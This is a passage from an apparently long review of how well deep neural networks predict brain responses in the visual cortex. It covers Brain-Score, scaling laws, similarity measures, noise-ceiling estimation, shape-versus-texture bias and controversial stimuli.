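A raw score of 0.45, for example, becomes 0.45 / 0.82, or about 0.55. Squaring 0.55 gives 0.30, so a network with this score would explain about 30% of the explainable variance at a typical site.

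Step 3 uses partial least squares regression with 25 components. This method combines the predictors into a few weighted sums, chosen to vary together with the neural responses, and predicts from those sums alone, whereas ridge regression limits the fit by penalising large weights. With 2,880 pictures, a regression on 25 sums can fit much less noise than one with 1,000 separate weights.

Each of the ten test sets contains every object, so the test pictures show objects already used in the fitting, but in new positions and on new backgrounds. Predicting responses to these pictures is easier than predicting responses to new objects. For most networks, the researchers also try several layers and report the best. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, checked whether choosing layers on the public data inflated their results,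 and found that scores on public and private data agreed almost perfectly.

### More accurate networks and IT

In the 2018 preprint, networks that were better at ImageNet generally had higher Brain-Scores, but the relation weakened above about 70% accuracy. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the relation had since reversed for IT. On three IT datasets from the Brain-Score website, the best scores among 104 networks fell as ImageNet accuracy rose.

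They found the same pattern with 135 networks and different recordings, taken from parts of IT that respond strongly to faces. Two monkeys each saw 14 colour photographs repeatedly, in different positions, so that each part of a photograph in turn fell where the neurons were sensitive. This produced a map of which parts the neurons responded to. They responded strongly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces, whereas the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks often responded to the background.

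Linsley and colleagues then trained six networks to use the parts of an image that people find informative. People had marked these parts on about 200,000 ImageNet photographs in an online game called ClickMe. In simplified form, training minimised

labelling error + λ × Σ (network's map − human map)²

where the network's map shows how much a small change at each point in the image would affect its output. These networks predicted IT significantly better than any of the others, at all three recording locations. This suggests that high accuracy isn't what prevents a good match with IT, and that the features networks learn in order to reach it may be the problem.

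The decline in scores is less certain than the finding that they stopped improving with accuracy. Each monkey saw only fourteen photographs, and the most accurate networks also differed from the others in size, design and training data, any of which could have lowered their scores. In one of the researchers' examples, a network with 74.3% accuracy predicted IT as well as one with 84.9%, which shows a lack of improvement but not a decline.

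### Scale, training images and training task

Gokce and Schrimpf avoided much of this confounding by training more than 600 classifiers themselves, varying the design, the size and the number of training images. They scored each network on V1, V2, V4, IT and the recognition behaviour that Rajalingham and colleagues had measured, then fitted curves to show how the scores rise with C, the amount of computation used in training:

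neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

C is measured in units of 10 trillion (10¹³) arithmetic operations. The curves give these values:

| Operations used in training | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²² | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The neural score levels off at 0.48, while the behavioural score keeps rising slowly towards 1. Halving the remaining distance to 1 takes about 100,000 times as much computation, so even if the trend continues, perfect agreement is far off.

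Adding training images helped more than enlarging the network. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that ten times as much computation is best used for about five times as many training samples and twice as many parameters. The kind of image also mattered. Networks trained on photographs of places scored below the curve for networks trained on general object collections, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped.

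Network design mattered mainly when training images were scarce. Some convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, matched neural data fairly well even before training. CORnet-S also did well with few images. Vision transformers needed many more to catch up, but with enough training images all the designs reached similar scores.

Human fMRI data support the same conclusion. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (2024), Conwell, Prince and colleagues compared how well 224 networks predicted fMRI responses and found that training images mattered more than architecture. Convolutional networks and transformers with matched training did about equally well.

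Training a network to recognize objects may not be essential for predicting neural responses. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, generated up to 100 million pictures of objects with a graphics program and trained the same network design on different tasks. A network trained only to estimate the object's distance had an average neural score of 0.399. One trained to name which of 117 categories the object belonged to scored 0.412, and one trained on ImageNet scored 0.430.

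The distance network never received a category label, but its pictures varied in category as well as distance. Xie and colleagues found evidence that networks pick up information about such properties even when the task doesn't require it. Networks trained on different tasks also had very similar early and middle layers. The 2014 studies showed that training for recognition is one way to get features that predict responses in the visual cortex, but this result suggests it isn't the only one. The category networks matched recognition behaviour better, as one would expect.

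### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compared different ranges of networks. Yamins and colleagues included many networks that could barely recognise anything, and among those, better recognition went with a much better match to IT. Linsley and colleagues compared networks that were already good classifiers. A curve that rises steeply and then flattens, the shape Gokce and Schrimpf found, would explain both the early correlation and its later disappearance.

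The plateau that Gokce and Schrimpf found doesn't explain the decline that Linsley and colleagues found. Part of the difference may be that Gokce and Schrimpf's headline figure averages four brain areas, whereas Linsley and colleagues looked only at IT. But IT was one of the areas where scale helped most in the 2025 study, so averaging alone can't explain the difference. The unusual face-area recordings can't explain it either, because the decline also appeared in Brain-Score's own IT data. A more likely reason is how the networks were trained. Gokce and Schrimpf used fairly standard training on two image collections, while Linsley and colleagues used finished networks whose developers had tried many ways to gain a few more points on ImageNet.

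Behavioural scores can keep rising after neural scores level off because the two kinds of benchmark measure different things. The behavioural score depends on which objects a network confuses in which pictures, and a network that recognises few objects can't reproduce the human pattern of confusions. Any feature that helps predict responses at a recording site raises the neural score, even if it doesn't help recognition. The neural benchmarks also involve more fitting, which can hide differences between networks.

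### Human recordings and networks trained without labels

Most of these scaling results come from classifiers and monkey recordings. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *scaling brain models*, extend the approach to fMRI, MEG and electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp with millisecond timing. They treat the network and its fitted mapping to the brain as a single model, and vary the network's training, the amount of neural data and the type of mapping. This can help show whether a plateau comes from the network or from the mapping.

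Scale does seem to help in DINOv3, a recent family of vision transformers trained without labels. Network size, amount of training and type of training image all affected the match with human fMRI and MEG recordings. The largest networks trained on the most human-centred photographs scored highest. This doesn't contradict the plateau in Gokce and Schrimpf's study, because that study used a different training task and different brain data.

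Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, used EEG to look for differences that best-layer scores can miss. Ten people had viewed 16,540 photographs used for fitting and another 200 used for testing. The test photographs appeared 80 times each, so averaging removed much of the noise. The researchers compared six convolutional networks with two vision transformers, DINOv2 and a version of CLIP, at every layer. The two types predicted EEG about equally well in their early layers. In deeper layers, the convolutional networks' predictions became much worse, while the transformers' stayed good.

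In a comparison by Baghel and colleagues, MoCo, which was trained without labels, scored 0.673, and an ImageNet classifier with the same design scored 0.670. This similarity counts against their suggestion that training to classify makes convolutional networks discard information that the brain keeps.

The transformers' advantage may instead come from preserving information about where things are in the image. They keep a separate representation of each image patch through every layer, whereas convolutional networks usually merge neighbouring locations from layer to layer. When the researchers pooled the patches, DINOv2's best correlation fell to 0.646. For all the networks, the match was strongest at electrodes over the back of the head, close to early visual areas, where the layout of the image matters a great deal. The result is therefore not good evidence that the transformers' deep layers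 resemble IT.

Video lets networks learn from something closer to a child's experience. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The network is given one frame and a tenth of the patches of another, taken a fraction of a second later, and is trained to predict the rest, which requires inferring what moved and how. It learned to track motion, judge which of two points is further away and separate objects from their surroundings, without labels for any of these tasks. Aw and colleagues also report that its internal representations align with neural responses, which suggests that a network can resemble the visual cortex without training on category labels or curated photographs.

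## What a high neural score leaves undetermined

Storrs and colleagues found that nine network designs matched human IT cortex about equally well after training and fitting. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, found a similar result with Brain-Score's monkey recordings. They scored 15 networks, from AlexNet to large vision transformers. The standard deviation of the scores was only 0.016 for IT, 0.023 for V4 and 0.021 for V2. Scores differed clearly only for V1, where networks with a first stage designed to imitate V1 neurons did best.

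Either these designs are about equally good models of the visual cortex, or the scoring method can't distinguish them. Brain recordings alone can't show which is true, because nobody knows which design is right. Han and colleagues therefore used networks whose design they knew in place of the brain.

### Whether the right network would win

They used six network designs, including AlexNet, the convolutional network ResNet-18, the recurrent CORnet-S and a vision transformer. One network stood in for the brain, and they tested how well each of the six designs predicted its activations on the 3,200 object pictures of the IT benchmark. The candidates always included the target network's own design, usually as a copy trained from a different random start. The researchers sampled noise-free activations from 3,000 units in each target layer. Neuroscientists usually have a few hundred noisy recording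 sites, so this was an easy version of their problem.

With linear regression, the correct design usually scored highest, but for several layers of VGG-11, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S, a different design had the highest median score. CORnet-S, for example, could score highest as a match for ResNet-18. ResNet-18 has no recurrent connections, so a researcher who trusted the ranking would have wrongly inferred that it had them. With linear CKA, the correct design always scored highest, though sometimes by a small margin.

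In practice, no candidate has exactly the brain's design, and researchers want to know which broad kind of network the brain resembles. Han and colleagues also tested whether scores can identify the kind of network, using 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers as candidates. The target belonged to one of these families, but its exact design was not among the candidates. The two families' scores overlapped in almost every layer, and the difference between them was not significant for 15 target layers with CKA and 10 with regression.

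Better data would help. Han and colleagues measured how clearly the right design stood out by

identifiability = (score of right design − average score of others) / (score of right design + average score of others)

If the right design scores 0.80 and the others average 0.70, the difference divided by the sum is 0.10 / 1.50, or about 0.07. This ratio was higher for pictures of objects and natural photographs than for the texture and noise patterns that Brain-Score used for V1 and V2. CKA also separated the designs better when it covered every unit in the target layer.

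But raising the scores further may not help much. AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. By this measure, a monkey's visual cortex resembles AlexNet about as closely as another AlexNet does, which is hard to believe.

### Different measures, different rankings

Studies that use different measures have reached conflicting conclusions about whether better networks are more like people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* recounts that Brain-Scores rose with ImageNet accuracy and then levelled off. A study using RSA found that more complex models matched neural activity less well. These studies also used different data, so the choice of measure may not be the only reason they disagree.

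According to Höfling and colleagues, Soni, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) found that measures of similarity between networks and brains rank networks inconsistently. Soni, Srivastava and colleagues state in the title of their July 2026 version, cited in *Contravariance Theory* (2026), that conclusions about networks and brains "depend strongly on the chosen similarity measure".

*How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) reports that neural and behavioural scores also correlate weakly across networks, and sometimes negatively. Averaging the two kinds of score hides this, and behavioural scores dominated Brain-Score's average at the time.

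Measures disagree partly because each ignores something different. Regression, unlike RSA, ignores how strongly a network represents a signal. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) gradually adjusted artificial data to score higher against recordings from five experiments on monkeys, to find out how high the data could score without encoding the variables that mattered for the monkeys' task. Linear regression and CKA gave different answers from angular Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of responses to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch.

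Agreement between two closely related measures is also weaker support than it may seem. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, RSA and CKA are nearly the same measure, so getting a result with both is only slightly stronger evidence than getting it with one.

Some results hold even when the method changes substantially. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that dimensions shared by many networks also tend to be more similar to the brain. This held with ridge regression, with regression that did not penalize large weights, and when each dimension had to match a single counterpart. In Höfling and colleagues' study, the V-JEPA 2 networks, which learn from video without labels, had the highest overall scores on both RSA and linear predictivity.

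### Another brain as the standard

A network's neural score is easier to interpret next to the score that another brain would get. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes this comparison as a standard for the field. Turing's original test concerned only behaviour. The NeuroAI version also requires that a network's internal representations differ from a brain's no more than one brain's differ from another's.

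The test works with any measure of similarity M:

1. Compute M between every two individuals of the species. With four monkeys there are 12 such values, counting each direction separately.
2. Compute M between the network and each individual, which gives four values.
3. Use a statistical test to check whether the two sets of values differ.

The network passes if the test finds no significant difference and the network is not systematically further from the animals than they are from one another. A small or noisy experiment makes the test easier to pass because it is less likely to detect a difference. With only four values for the network, the test could easily miss a moderate gap.

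Researchers often compare networks with a noise ceiling estimated from repeated measurements of the same individual. The similarity between two individuals' brains is usually lower than that ceiling. Suppose that, after correction for noise, a network scores 0.60 and another monkey's brain scores 0.66. The network is 0.40 short of a perfect score, but its score is 91% of the other brain's.

Feather and colleagues estimate that the best networks predict brain responses about 90% as well as another brain does on the classic macaque IT benchmark and on some human fMRI data. They conclude that these benchmarks are nearly saturated and that the field needs new ones more than small gains on the old ones. In monkeys' dorsomedial frontal cortex, however, the best networks predict responses far less well than another monkey's brain does.

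Feather and colleagues also use the comparison to answer Malhotra and Bowers (2024), who claimed that networks' predictions of IT depend disproportionately on the background of the picture. They reply that IT itself encodes more than the object's category, so a network that picks up background information may be capturing information that IT also encodes. To settle this, researchers would have to measure how much background information IT contains and compare that with how much the network uses.

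A network that predicts a person's brain activity better than another person's brain does may still be an imperfect model. The best of Höfling and colleagues' 47 networks did better than another brain on linear predictivity, for ten people watching three-second videos. But measurement noise weakens a brain scan's predictions, and a network's features contain no such noise. Suppose two people's voxels carry the same signal, and half the variance in each recording is noise. One person's recording then correlates with the true signal at only √0.5, or 0.71. A network that correlates with the signal at 0.75 will predict the other person's voxel better, even though it lacks part of the signal that the first person's brain carries in full.

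Feather and colleagues recommend correcting for noise on both sides of the comparison. Höfling and colleagues computed a second standard by averaging the other nine people's responses, which reduces noise. This standard was substantially higher, and they suggest it may be a more meaningful target for networks.

### How a region relates to other regions

Many networks in the video study were practically tied. Höfling and colleagues bootstrapped over the ten people to get a 95% interval for the best network's average score in each region, and counted any network whose average fell within it as equivalent to the best. Most regions had several such networks, including ones with very different designs and training, such as V-JEPA 2, CLIP and a network trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

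To separate the tied networks, the researchers looked at how each one matched the rest of the visual cortex. One person's V1 most closely resembles another person's V1, then nearby areas, then distant ones. Each of the 19 regions they studied has its own pattern of resemblance, which a good model of that region should reproduce.

Here is an invented example with three regions:

| Compared with another person's | V1 | V4 | Face area |
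|---|---|---|---|
| A person's V1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Layer of network A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Layer of network B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Networks A and B match V1 equally well, so an ordinary benchmark would give them the same score. But they differ in how their match varies across brain regions. Network A's pattern of matches correlates with V1's own pattern at 0.99, while network B's correlates at 0 because its layer matches every region about equally well, which V1 does not.

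The real patterns were very consistent from person to person. For six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections between regions more than chance would explain. Those connections were estimated from scans of 1,065 other people. No network reproduced the real patterns as well as another person's brain did. The networks with the best ordinary scores were often not the best on this test, and the V-JEPA 2 networks did poorly for most regions. For most regions, few networks were equivalent to the best on both tests.

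These results come from RSA. Höfling and colleagues argue that a high ordinary score may be enough for researchers who only want to predict brain responses, but that claims about how the brain computes need stronger evidence.

### Which parts of the response a network predicts

Two networks can also predict a brain region's response equally well while capturing different parts of it. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences in fMRI responses from eight people who each saw the same 515 photographs several times. In this analysis, a dimension of the response is a pattern of activity across a region that strengthens or weakens from picture to picture.

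They proceeded as follows:

1. They split one person's repeated responses into halves and predicted one half from the other. Patterns that this procedure recovered consistently formed the reference, and each received a weight ω according to how consistent it was.
2. They predicted the same person's responses from a network or from someone else's brain, and found which patterns those predictions contained.
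3. They gave each reference pattern a coverage c, from 0 if the predictions missed it to 1 if they contained it fully.

The summary score for the first k patterns is

recovery = (ω₁c₁ + … + ωₖcₖ) / (ω₁ + … + ωₖ)

Suppose three patterns have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. A network with coverages of 1, 0.5 and 0 has a recovery of (0.9 + 0.3 + 0) / 2.0, or 0.60. A second network, with coverages of 1, 1 and 0.8, has a recovery of 0.95. If the first pattern accounts for most of the variation in the response, the two networks could still have nearly the same prediction accuracy.

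On average, another person's brain recovered 96% of the leading pattern and 87% of the first ten together. Nakamura and colleagues also compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same design. In 29 pairs, the two networks' prediction accuracies were within 0.01 of each other. The average difference in accuracy across these pairs was 0.0024, but the trained networks' recovery, averaged over the first ten values of k, was 0.149 higher.

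To judge whether such differences matter, the researchers looked at pairs of human brains that predicted a third person's responses about equally well. Ninety per cent of those pairs differed in recovery by less than 0.035. Of the 29 pairs of networks, 23 differed by more than that, and the trained network had higher recovery in 21 of those 23. Trained networks kept their advantage when the researchers limited every prediction to two or three patterns, so higher recovery doesn't simply come from using more patterns.

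The study covered areas V1 to V4, where untrained networks can do fairly well on ordinary scores, so the result may not extend to IT. Recovery shows only whether a network's predictions contain a pattern. The predictions might still get the pattern's strength wrong for individual pictures.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Linear predictivity measures how well network features predict neurons. A network may score well even if the neurons can't predict its features, because the score doesn't penalise features the brain lacks. Muzellec and Kar (2026), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, proposed testing both directions and called the second "reverse predictivity". Nakamura and colleagues summarise that paper's result as showing that the network dimensions that help predict brain activity can't always be recovered from it.

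A network can predict a neuron perfectly even when the neuron can't reproduce any of the units used in the prediction. Suppose a neuron responds only to an object's shape, while one network unit responds to shape plus background and another to background alone. Subtracting the second unit from the first leaves shape, so together they predict the neuron perfectly. But if shape and background vary independently and by equal amounts, the neuron explains half the variance of the first unit and none of the second.

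A poor reverse score could also mean that the electrodes missed the relevant neurons. A few hundred recording sites cover a tiny fraction of IT, but researchers can read out every unit in a network. Predicting one monkey's recordings from another's would give a fairer standard, since it would show how much a similarly small sample of neurons can recover from a real brain.

### Changing the score while keeping the outputs

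Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) showed in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* that a network's neural score can change substantially while its outputs stay almost the same. People usually treat the score, however, as a property of the network's design and training.

A tiny network that doubles its input and then triples the result gives the same answers as one that triples first and then doubles, but the number in between is different. Large networks can differ internally in far more ways while still giving the same answers, and these differences can go well beyond rescaling.

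Huang and colleagues start from a trained network and measure how far a modified version departs from it:

L = ½ × average of (new outputs − original outputs)²

For a small change δ to the weights, L is approximately ½ δᵀHδ, where the matrix H (the Hessian) describes how sensitive the outputs are to changes in each direction. In most trained networks, a few directions have a large effect and a great many have almost none. The method repeats three steps:

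1. Take a small step along the directions that hardly affect the outputs, chosen to raise or lower some other quantity.
2. Correct any drift in the outputs with a few ordinary training steps.
3. Recalculate the directions when the old ones no longer work well.

In one experiment, researchers made a vision transformer's representations as different as possible from the original ones. They changed the weights by only 1.3%, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 1%, but the representations' similarity to the originals, measured by CKA, fell below that of an untrained network. Random weight changes that reduced accuracy as much left CKA above 0.98, so general damage to the network doesn't explain the drop in similarity. The modified and original networks also had a high error consistency, about 0.8, on four sets of test images. Two networks can therefore fail on largely the same images while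 representing them very differently.

The researchers then steered the IT score itself, using the benchmark of 168 sites and 3,200 pictures. They started from the network at the top of Brain-Score's neural leaderboard and steered its score down to 0.618 and up to 0.719, a range of about 0.10. The scores of seven unmodified networks with different architectures spanned 0.074. The steered networks gave the same top label as the original on at least 94% of images, and their scores for V1, V2 and V4 hardly changed.

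On pictures and recording sites not used in the steering, the range was only 0.039, so more than half of the 0.10 came from fitting the particular pictures and sites that were used. The 0.039 is still about half the spread across the seven architectures. A smaller vision transformer had the lowest score of the seven, and its score moved between 0.546 and 0.627 on new pictures. That range of 0.081 is slightly larger than the spread, but Huang and colleagues do not say that the recording sites were also new, so this may be a less demanding test.

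These results make it risky to attribute a gap of a few hundredths in IT scores to architecture. They don't show how much chance affects real rankings, because normal training doesn't optimize for high or low scores, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it reaches only a narrow subset of possible solutions. Training many copies of each design from different random starts would show how much scores vary in practice.

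### Errors in the noise ceiling

Corrected scores also depend on the noise ceiling, which researchers have to estimate. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) compares five common estimation methods. It works out mathematically what most of them estimate, then checks the results on simulated data and on real fMRI and EEG recordings.

Standard methods such as the corrected split-half correlation work well when every repetition contains the same signal and there are enough pictures. If the signal differs between repetitions, they treat some of it as noise and usually underestimate the ceiling.

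This is most likely when the repetitions come from different people. Suppose a stimulus produces two unrelated signals, A and B, of equal strength. A voxel in one person's brain responds to both, and the corresponding voxel in another person's responds only to A. Even without noise, the two voxels correlate at only 0.71. But a network with features for A and B, fitted separately to each person, could predict both voxels perfectly. If researchers took 0.71 as the ceiling, this network would get an impossible corrected score of 1.41, and a network that captured only A would appear to model the first person's voxel perfectly.

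Repetitions within one person are safer, but electrode positions or alertness can change between sessions, and people may respond differently to a picture they have already seen. Maier and colleagues also found that a method Brain-Score uses for some data, which extrapolates from the available participants to an unlimited number, tends to set the ceiling too low. They suggest this may explain why published scores often exceed it. If the same noise affects several repetitions, however, every method counts it as signal and sets the ceiling too high.

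When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the uncorrected score to that score divided by the lower bound, capped at 1. For example, if the uncorrected correlation is 0.40 and the lower bound is 0.50, the range is 0.40 to 0.80.

If every network's score on a benchmark is divided by the same ceiling, an error in the ceiling doesn't change the networks' ranking on that benchmark, but it does change how close they seem to a perfect score and how much the benchmark contributes to an average with others. Maier and colleagues didn't test recordings from electrodes implanted in the brain, so it is unclear whether the ceiling of 0.82 for the monkey IT benchmark has a similar error.

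### What better measures could fix

Some of these faults can be fixed technically. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* reports that CKA in its usual form gives high scores even to pairs of random tables when there are few pictures and many voxels. A corrected formula removes this bias. Better estimates and ranges for the noise ceiling can also reduce the harm from errors in it.

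The choice between measures is harder, but comparisons between animals can guide it. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes using the kind of mapping that relates one animal's brain to another's, since too strict a mapping will make even two monkeys' IT cortices seem different and too flexible a mapping will fit nearly any network. Feather and colleagues likewise recommend the strictest mapping that suits the scientific question. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) proposes a different criterion, that systems which behave differently should get lower similarity scores, but leaves open which measures meet it.

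Tests of cross-region patterns, recovery and reverse prediction can rule out networks that tie on an ordinary score. Huang and colleagues' method could show how demanding these tests are. If researchers can steer a network to pass one of them without changing its outputs, passing it is also weak evidence of how the network produces those outputs.

No formula can correct for pictures in which different properties vary together. Suppose the three pairs formed from three pictures differ in texture by 1, 2 and 3 units, and in shape by 2, 4 and 6 units. A system that represents only texture and one that represents only shape will then have perfectly correlated tables of dissimilarities. Dujmovic et al. (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, showed in simulations that such correlations between properties can produce high RSA scores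 for systems that classify objects in very different ways. They argue that current image sets probably contain these correlations, and that researchers need to alter the images to remove them.

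## Images designed to make networks and people disagree

In most photographs, an object's shape and texture indicate the same label, so an observer who relies on shape and one who relies on texture will mostly agree. If each labels 95% of photographs correctly, they give the same label to at least 90%.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, describe how a network could agree with people by using a property that people never consider. Owners usually photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to tell pets from wild animals by the traces that cameras leave in pictures, and it would agree with people on nearly every new photograph of the same kind. A less accurate network that used the animals' appearance would work more like a person but agree with people less often. To tell such networks apart,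 researchers make images in which different properties point to different answers.

### Shape against texture

In 2016, *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* reported that classification networks pick up many aspects of shape that people notice, without being trained specifically on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks instead rely mainly on texture. They first tried silhouettes and outlines, which networks recognised much less well than people did. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have done worse because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

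They used style transfer, in which a program adjusts an image until a network's features match the layout of one picture and the texture of another. It measures texture with a Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every two features i and j:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₘ Fᵢₘ Fⱼₘ

Here Fᵢₘ is the activation of feature i at position m. Suppose a feature for grey has activations of 1, 1 and 0 at three positions, and a feature for wrinkles has 1, 0 and 0. Their entry in the table is 1, and shuffling the three positions doesn't change it. The table therefore records which features occur together but not where.

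From 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, the researchers made 1,280 images in 16 categories. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The score, called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

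People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Much of this difference came from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested a network that could use only patches nine pixels wide. Its top five guesses included the right label for 70.0% of images when it was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on the repainted ones. Training on ordinary ImageNet photographs therefore does little to make a network learn overall shape.

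### What the shape-texture test measures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues found three flaws in this test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). The texture pictures also contain colours and pieces of shape. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it more influence on a network that adds up evidence across the image. The response icons were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to choose by shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) supports the second point. When the researchers removed the textured background and gradually restored it, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion.

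Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting photographs into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. A smoothing filter reduced texture, and conversion to grey removed colour. Twenty people labelled the images, choosing from written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs:

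| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Removing local shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's performance most, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. That would fit the 2016 report. It would also fit a later finding, described in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023), that convolutional networks are insensitive to an object's overall shape.

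However, the columns are not equally severe tests. By the researchers' own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing observers within a column is therefore safer. With texture reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so that network still depended on texture more than people did. The dispute is also partly about what "texture" means. In the original test, a picture filled with bottles counted as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape.

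Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in such images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. Convolutional networks that could give any ImageNet label named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, on average. Shape bias counts only the answers that match the shape or the texture, so it is 80% both for a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right and for one that gets 80% and 20%.

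Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new images that each show one clear cue, from ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures. For each kind of cue, they scored a network by averaging 1 divided by the rank it gave the correct label. A network that ranks the correct label first, second and fourth on three images scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. For ResNet-50, texture's share of the two scores' total was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images. But the new images never put the two cues in conflict, and the shape and texture categories differ. The result shows that ResNet-50 can use both cues about equally well, but not which one it follows when they disagree.

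The new test also gives a different result for adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered slightly to mislead it. On the older images, this training seemed to increase the preference for shape more than methods designed to do so. On the new images, Kim and colleagues found no significant effect on preference and no increase in the use of either cue.

### Larger image-text models

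CLIP's profile in Burgert and colleagues' table is very close to people's, which suggests that training on large collections of captioned images narrows the gap. In the original conflict test, however, a large CLIP reaches a shape bias of only about 60%. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbot-style models, which combine an image network with a language model, on the same images. Their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74% when they chose from a list of categories. It was much the same when they wrote short captions, except for one model at 38%.

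Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by rewording the question, with little effect on its accuracy. In the original study, people told to identify the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%, compared with 96% without such instructions. None of the models reached 96%, but they date from 2024 or earlier, and the icons may have raised people's shape bias.

Newer models still follow misleading cues when positions in a flat picture conflict with the three-dimensional scene it shows. *CueClash* (2026) tests models with questions about relations between objects in such scenes, where the objects' positions in the picture sometimes suggest the wrong answer. A model that used only these positions would score 50%, with an accuracy gap of 100 percentage points between questions where they help and questions where they mislead. GPT-5.5 scored 78% with a gap of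 35 points, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82% with a gap of 25.

Asking the models to reason step by step hardly changed these results. Adding an overhead map of the scene raised both scores above 90% and cut both gaps to 5 points, so the models could work out the relations once they had the layout but had difficulty getting depth from the picture. The more often the same cue misleads people, the less this difficulty separates the models from them.

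### Images that divide two networks

In a cue conflict, the researcher has to guess in advance which properties matter. Golan and colleagues let the networks determine the images instead. They took two networks, A and B, and searched for an image in which A sees a 7 and B sees a 3. Whatever people see in it, at least one of the networks must be wrong about them. The score to maximise is

c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

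where p_A(7) is the probability that A gives to a 7 being present. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.05 to a 7, the four values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, so c is 0.8. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise c. The researchers accepted images that reached at least 0.75.

The researchers compared nine networks that classify handwritten digits and seven that classify the small CIFAR-10 photographs, which Battleday and colleagues also used. Thirty people judged 720 controversial digit images and 100 ordinary ones. Another 60 judged controversial and ordinary images based on CIFAR-10. For each image, people rated how likely each category was to be present, from 0% to 100%, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the networks' probabilities.

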